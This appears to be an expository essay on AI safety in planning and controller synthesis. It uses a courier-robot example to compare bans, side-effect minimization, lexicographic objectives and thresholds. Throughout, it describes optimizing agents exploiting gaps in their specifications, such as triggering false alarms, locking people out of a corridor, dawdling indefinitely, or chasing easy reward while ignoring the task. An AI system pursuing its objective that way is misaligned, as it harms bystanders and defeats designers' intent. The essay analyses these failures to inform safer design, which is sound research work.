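The robot must now deliver the parcel without first breaking glass or locking the corridor. Plans B and C always fail, while plan A, the careful route, still succeeds with probability 0.97. A maximizer and a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 would both choose plan A.

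Software can enforce a ban like this once somebody has written it down. In classical planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that is certain to reach a goal from a known starting state. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) adds a condition that must stay false throughout the plan. Its planners learn during the search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition. In a large-scale experiment, this often worked better than only discarding states in which the condition already held.

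But the new formula bans only what the designer thought of. Suppose plan D sets off the fire alarm to empty the corridor and succeeds with probability 0.99. It breaks no glass and locks nothing, so a maximizer will prefer it to the careful route. If the designer bans false alarms, the maximizer will move to the next most reliable permitted plan, such as inviting everyone to a fake meeting on another floor. A satisficer has no reason to prefer plan D but may still pick it.

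### Facts that the goal leaves out

Classical planners describe a state of the world as a list of the facts that are true in it, and a goal as a short list of facts that must be true at the end. *Agent+P* (2025), which uses this kind of planning to guide agents that operate user interfaces, counts any state that meets all the listed conditions as a goal state. If the goal is to have an alarm set for seven o'clock, a phone with the alarm set and every contact deleted is also in a goal state.

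*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues) defines a side effect as any change that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. Suppose a model of the courier's office contains 20 facts besides the delivery, and the robot could leave each of them true or false. There are then 2²⁰, or about a million, possible final states in which the parcel has arrived. Fixing the value of one fact halves that number, so fixing one for the glass and one for the corridor still leaves about 262,000. Fixing all 20 would leave one state, but probably no plan could reach it, because the robot has to drain its battery and open some doors. So the designer has to decide which facts may change.

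Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, give several reasons why designers leave things out of a goal. They may not foresee a side effect, the model may have no word for it, or they may not know that the model has one. They may also misunderstand what a word refers to, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". Untrained users may expect a machine to respect ordinary social norms, such as not injuring people, without anyone writing them into the goal.

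These mistakes were less likely when one person built the model and wrote the goal by hand. Klassen and colleagues expect them to become more common as planners use models learned from data. But a learned model might contain many facts the designer never considered, and a planner could try to avoid changing them. This can't protect everything, because, as Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) point out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, incomplete models are inevitable for systems working in the open world.

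### Leaving things as they were

A planner can search among all the plans that reach the goal for one with the fewest side effects, instead of relying on a list of bans. The simplest score in Klassen and colleagues' paper counts how many facts differ between the start and the end. It counts every change equally unless the designer gives some a greater weight, so the planner will break the glass, which changes one fact, rather than take a careful route that leaves two doors open. The score also ignores temporary changes. If a courier locks the corridor, delivers the parcel and unlocks the corridor again, the score counts no side effects, even if the locked corridor kept people from their meetings.

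Their other scores measure how the plan affects other agents. The designer lists goals these agents might have, and the planner counts how many were reachable before the plan but not after it. In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route puts all three out of reach, for a score of 3. The truck can also clean up to three squares, and a plan that does so puts only the wood out of reach, for a score of 1.

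A stricter score is based on whether each animal can still follow its planned route. The cleaner plan scores 2 on this measure, because the raccoon can still reach the fountain but has to take another route.

The designer still has to write a list, but a list of goals can catch side effects that nobody foresaw. A designer who writes that the beaver may want to reach the tree doesn't need to think of oil. However, the method can miss damage that blocks no listed goal. If the courier leaves the corridor locked, it blocks anyone whose goal lies at the other end, but a hole in a glass door blocks nobody. Plan B would therefore get a perfect score unless the designer had listed a goal that depends on the glass, such as keeping the building warm.

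This criterion brings back less optimization pressure than most. The score counts only goals that were reachable at the start, so it can't fall below 0, and a planner can't improve on a plan that scores 0. When the score is above 0, though, the planner would accept a ten-hour detour to save one more goal. Klassen and colleagues list handling action costs among the features that such planners still need.

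Classical planning also assumes that nobody else acts while the robot carries out its plan. In a busy office, a robot that tried to keep the world close to its starting state would have a reason to stop other people from changing it. Klassen and colleagues quote an earlier warning about this. Their experiments used hand-built models that already contained the relevant facts, such as which squares had oil on them.

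### Satisfy first, then optimise

Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), in *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*, give the synthesis tool a formula and a separate score, so that it can rank passing controllers without more clauses. They say that clauses against unwanted behaviour are easy to forget and difficult to get right, and often produce a specification that no controller can satisfy. Any controller that satisfies the formula ranks above any that doesn't, and the score ranks those that satisfy it. This order is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

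Their example is a controller that must answer each request with a grant, either at once or one step later:

G(r → (g ∨ X g))

Three controllers satisfy this formula. The designer might score them by giving a point for each step without a grant, or a point for each step without an *unnecessary* grant. The table gives the average per step against the least favourable sequence of requests:

| Controller | A point for each step without a grant | A point for each step without an unnecessary grant |
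|---|---|---|
| Grants at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Grants exactly when there is a request | 0 | 1 |
| Waits one step whenever it can | ½ | 1 |

Penalizing all grants favours the controller that keeps clients waiting. If a client makes a request at every step, the prompt controller grants at every step, while the slow one grants only at every second step. Penalizing only unnecessary grants removes this advantage but leaves the two controllers tied. The designer could rank speed first and unnecessary grants second, so that the prompt controller would rank higher. Speed alone wouldn't be enough, because a controller that grants at every step, even without requests, is just as fast.

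The lower-ranked wishes can also be formulas. *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2019) combines a formula that the controller must satisfy with others that it should violate as little as possible. If "always quiet" is one of these wishes, the best controller is always quiet, the next best is quiet from some point on, the third is quiet infinitely often, and the worst is quiet only finitely often. Each level is a formula, so the designer can see exactly what the controller guarantees. But a controller that is quiet forever after a noisy hour gets the same value as one that is quiet forever after a noisy year. Dimitrova and colleagues tested the method on robot navigation and on sharing electricity among loads in a power network.

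### The robot that mostly stands still

Suppose the designer relaxes the controller's deadline to "eventually", giving G(r → F g), and still penalizes every grant. A controller that issues one grant every k steps scores 1 − 1/k, which is 0.9 for k = 10 and 0.999 for k = 1,000. All these controllers satisfy the formula, and a slower one always scores higher. Only a controller with unlimited memory can score 1, for example by granting at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Bloem and colleagues conclude that asking for something to happen as rarely as possible may not be useful when the formula only requires it to happen eventually.

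Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, faced the same problem in a reinforcement learning version of the method. Their algorithm looks for the lowest-cost policy among those most likely to satisfy the specification. The cost combines the cost of getting started with the long-run average cost per step. They wanted to separate what a task requires from what is merely desirable, so that saving energy could never compensate for failing the task.

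In one of their test worlds, a robot in a grid of two rows and five columns has to visit an office and then a coffee room, over and over:

G F(office ∧ X F coffee)

At each step the robot can move in one of four directions or do nothing. The learned policy does nothing with high probability and occasionally makes a random move. Over an endless run, the random moves take the robot to both rooms infinitely often, so the policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. If the robot moved once in 1,000 steps on average, even the shortest loop, which is eight moves long, would take about 8,000 steps. Voloshin and colleagues say that a single loop can take exponential time.

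They explain the idle robot by saying that the agent has an incentive to stay in place. That doesn't quite fit their experiment, in which every step cost 1, including doing nothing, so every policy had the same average cost per step and standing still saved nothing. It seems that the cost left the policies tied and the idle robot resulted from how the algorithm chose among them.

A realistic energy cost would create the incentive, though. Suppose a move costs 1, a step spent doing nothing costs 0.1, and the robot waits for K steps during each eight-move loop. Its average cost per step is (8 + 0.1K) ÷ (8 + K):

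| Steps spent waiting per loop | Average cost per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | just over 0.1 |

The robot scores better the less often it does its job. The formula alone allowed it to dawdle, but the second criterion gives it a reason to dawdle as much as possible. A criterion meant to improve on indifference therefore selects a degenerate way of satisfying the formula.

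To get the robot moving, Voloshin and colleagues wrote a tighter formula. It requires the robot to reach the office in one step, to be in the coffee room five steps after each time it is in the office, and in the office five steps after each time it is in the coffee room. The robot then completes a loop every ten steps. But the designer has to know that five steps are enough, because no policy could satisfy the formula if the rooms were seven steps apart. They also suggest a different remedy, a cost function that favours reaching the required places quickly and repeatedly.

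A task that ends is less exposed to this problem. If the courier is penalised for every step until it delivers the parcel, waiting increases the total penalty. However, the route with the lowest penalty may be through the glass door. The penalty also leaves some behaviour unspecified. In a version of Pac-Man, the agent had to collect some food and always avoid a ghost. It learned to collect the food quickly and then stayed close to the ghost, because neither the formula nor the penalty favoured keeping a distance.

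Their definition of the cost leaves another gap because it counts only runs that satisfy the formula. If the courier broke glass only on the 3% of runs in which it fails to deliver the parcel, the damage would add nothing to its cost, even if the designer had set a high penalty for broken glass.

### How much weight the task gets

When success is uncertain, ranking the task above the second criterion brings back the pressure that indifference was supposed to remove. The second criterion only breaks exact ties in satisfaction probability, so the courier will lock the corridor however much weight that criterion gives to the people shut out.

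*Deep Policy Optimization with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) has the same aim but uses neural networks, which are trained to maximize a single number. That number is the ordinary reward plus λ times a score for satisfying the formula. The best policy for this sum is also the best policy under the lexicographic order if λ exceeds the range of possible total rewards divided by the gap between the best score for satisfying the formula and the next best.

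To see what λ does, suppose each of the courier's plans gets a consideration score for how little it disturbs other people, and staying at the charging dock gets a perfect 1. The last three columns add λ times the satisfaction probability to this score:

| Plan | Satisfaction probability | Consideration | λ = 0.05 | λ = 10 | λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the dock | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
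| A: careful route | 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 10.60 | 39.70 |
| B: breaks the door | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 10.20 | 39.30 |
| C: locks the corridor | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 10.05 | 39.90 |

With a weight of 0.05 the robot never leaves the dock, with 10 it takes the careful route, and with 40 it locks the corridor. The consideration scores span 0.9 and the gap in success probability is 0.025, so the theorem guarantees the lexicographic order for any weight above 0.9 ÷ 0.025 = 36. Any weight high enough to guarantee that the task comes first therefore makes the robot lock people out. The designer gets the careful route only with a lower weight, which makes the objective an ordinary trade-off again.

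In synthesis, the designer can sometimes calculate a sufficient weight in advance. Bloem and colleagues use whole-number rewards and a finite number of states, n, so any two different long-run averages must differ by at least 1/n². A learning agent rarely has such a guarantee. Shah and colleagues say the gap is often unknown, so they treat λ as a setting to tune, for example by raising it until the learned policy stops changing much.

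Training can also go wrong when the weights are correct in theory. In one of Shah and colleagues' test worlds, an agent had to visit red, yellow and green regions repeatedly without entering a blue one, and it also earned ordinary reward in purple regions. It got no reward for the formula until it had visited all three colours, while the purple regions gave reward immediately. The trained agent visited the nearby purple regions and ignored the formula. When Shah and colleagues rewarded each step of progress around the circuit, the agent learned to follow the formula and still collect high reward. Metoyer's agents failed in a similar way, by continuing to press a button when an ideal agent would have finished the task.

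### A second criterion that can be good enough

The designer can relax either criterion by replacing "as good as possible" with "good enough". Relaxing the task gives the method of Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, which guarantees a minimum probability of satisfying the task and then optimizes a second objective. If the minimum is 0.95 and the second objective is consideration, the courier takes the careful route. It still searches for the plan with the highest consideration score, so the outcome depends on how well that score measures consideration.

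Bansal, Kavraki and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals*, relax the other criterion. The controller must satisfy the formula, but its total discounted reward only has to reach a threshold. They chose a threshold because attempts to combine temporal logic with optimizing the reward had not produced a sound algorithm, meaning one whose answers are always correct. The threshold version already had a sound algorithm, but only for whole-number discount factors. A factor of 2 halves a reward for every step of delay, so harm at step 20 would lower the total by less than a millionth of what the same harm would at the start. With a factor of 1.01, that harm would still count at about 82% of its full value. They gave the first sound algorithm for fractional factors and demonstrated it on robot planning problems.

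A threshold removes the endless chain of ever-slower controllers. If the controller that must eventually grant requests needs a score of only 0.9, one grant every ten steps is enough. It gains nothing by waiting longer, but it still may, because a controller that grants once in a million steps also passes. The threshold only limits how often grants occur, so the designer needs a separate limit on delay.

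The courier example works out better. If the robot needs a satisfaction probability of at least 0.95 and a consideration score of at least 0.8, only the careful route qualifies. The robot has no reason to lock the corridor for a slightly better chance of delivery, or to take a ten-hour detour to be slightly more considerate. However, the designer gives up improvements beyond the thresholds. A route with a consideration score of 0.99 would count as no better than one with 0.9, and the robot might ignore it even if it had no drawbacks. The result also depends on where the thresholds are set, because lowering the second one to 0.5 would let the robot break the door.

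### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What the designer must know | Pressure it restores | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban particular changes | Every harmful change, and a word for it in the model | A maximizer moves to the most reliable plan that nobody has banned | Steinmetz and colleagues: a large-scale experiment in classical planning |
| Minimize side effects | Which facts matter, or what other agents may want to do | Any amount of effort to prevent one more side effect, until none remain | Klassen and colleagues: hand-built planning problems |
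| Satisfy first, then optimize | A score that stays sensible at its extremes | Maximal satisfaction probability, then an extreme score | Voloshin and colleagues: small simulated worlds; Shah and colleagues: neural networks in simulated worlds |
| Set a threshold for the second criterion | A level that is both acceptable and achievable | None from that criterion once the threshold is met | Bansal and colleagues: robot planning problems |

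Thresholds on both criteria come closest to narrowing the choice of plans without reintroducing optimisation pressure. They avoid that pressure by leaving some choice open, so the designer still needs a rule for choosing among the plans that qualify. A natural candidate is to sample from a trusted reference policy, as a quantilizer does. None of the experiments in the table tried that combination.

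All four remedies also rely on somebody noticing what the formula and the score leave out. Counting successful runs wouldn't reveal the omission, since the robot that stood still satisfied its formula with probability 1. Voloshin and colleagues could see the problem because the grid was small enough for them to draw the whole policy.
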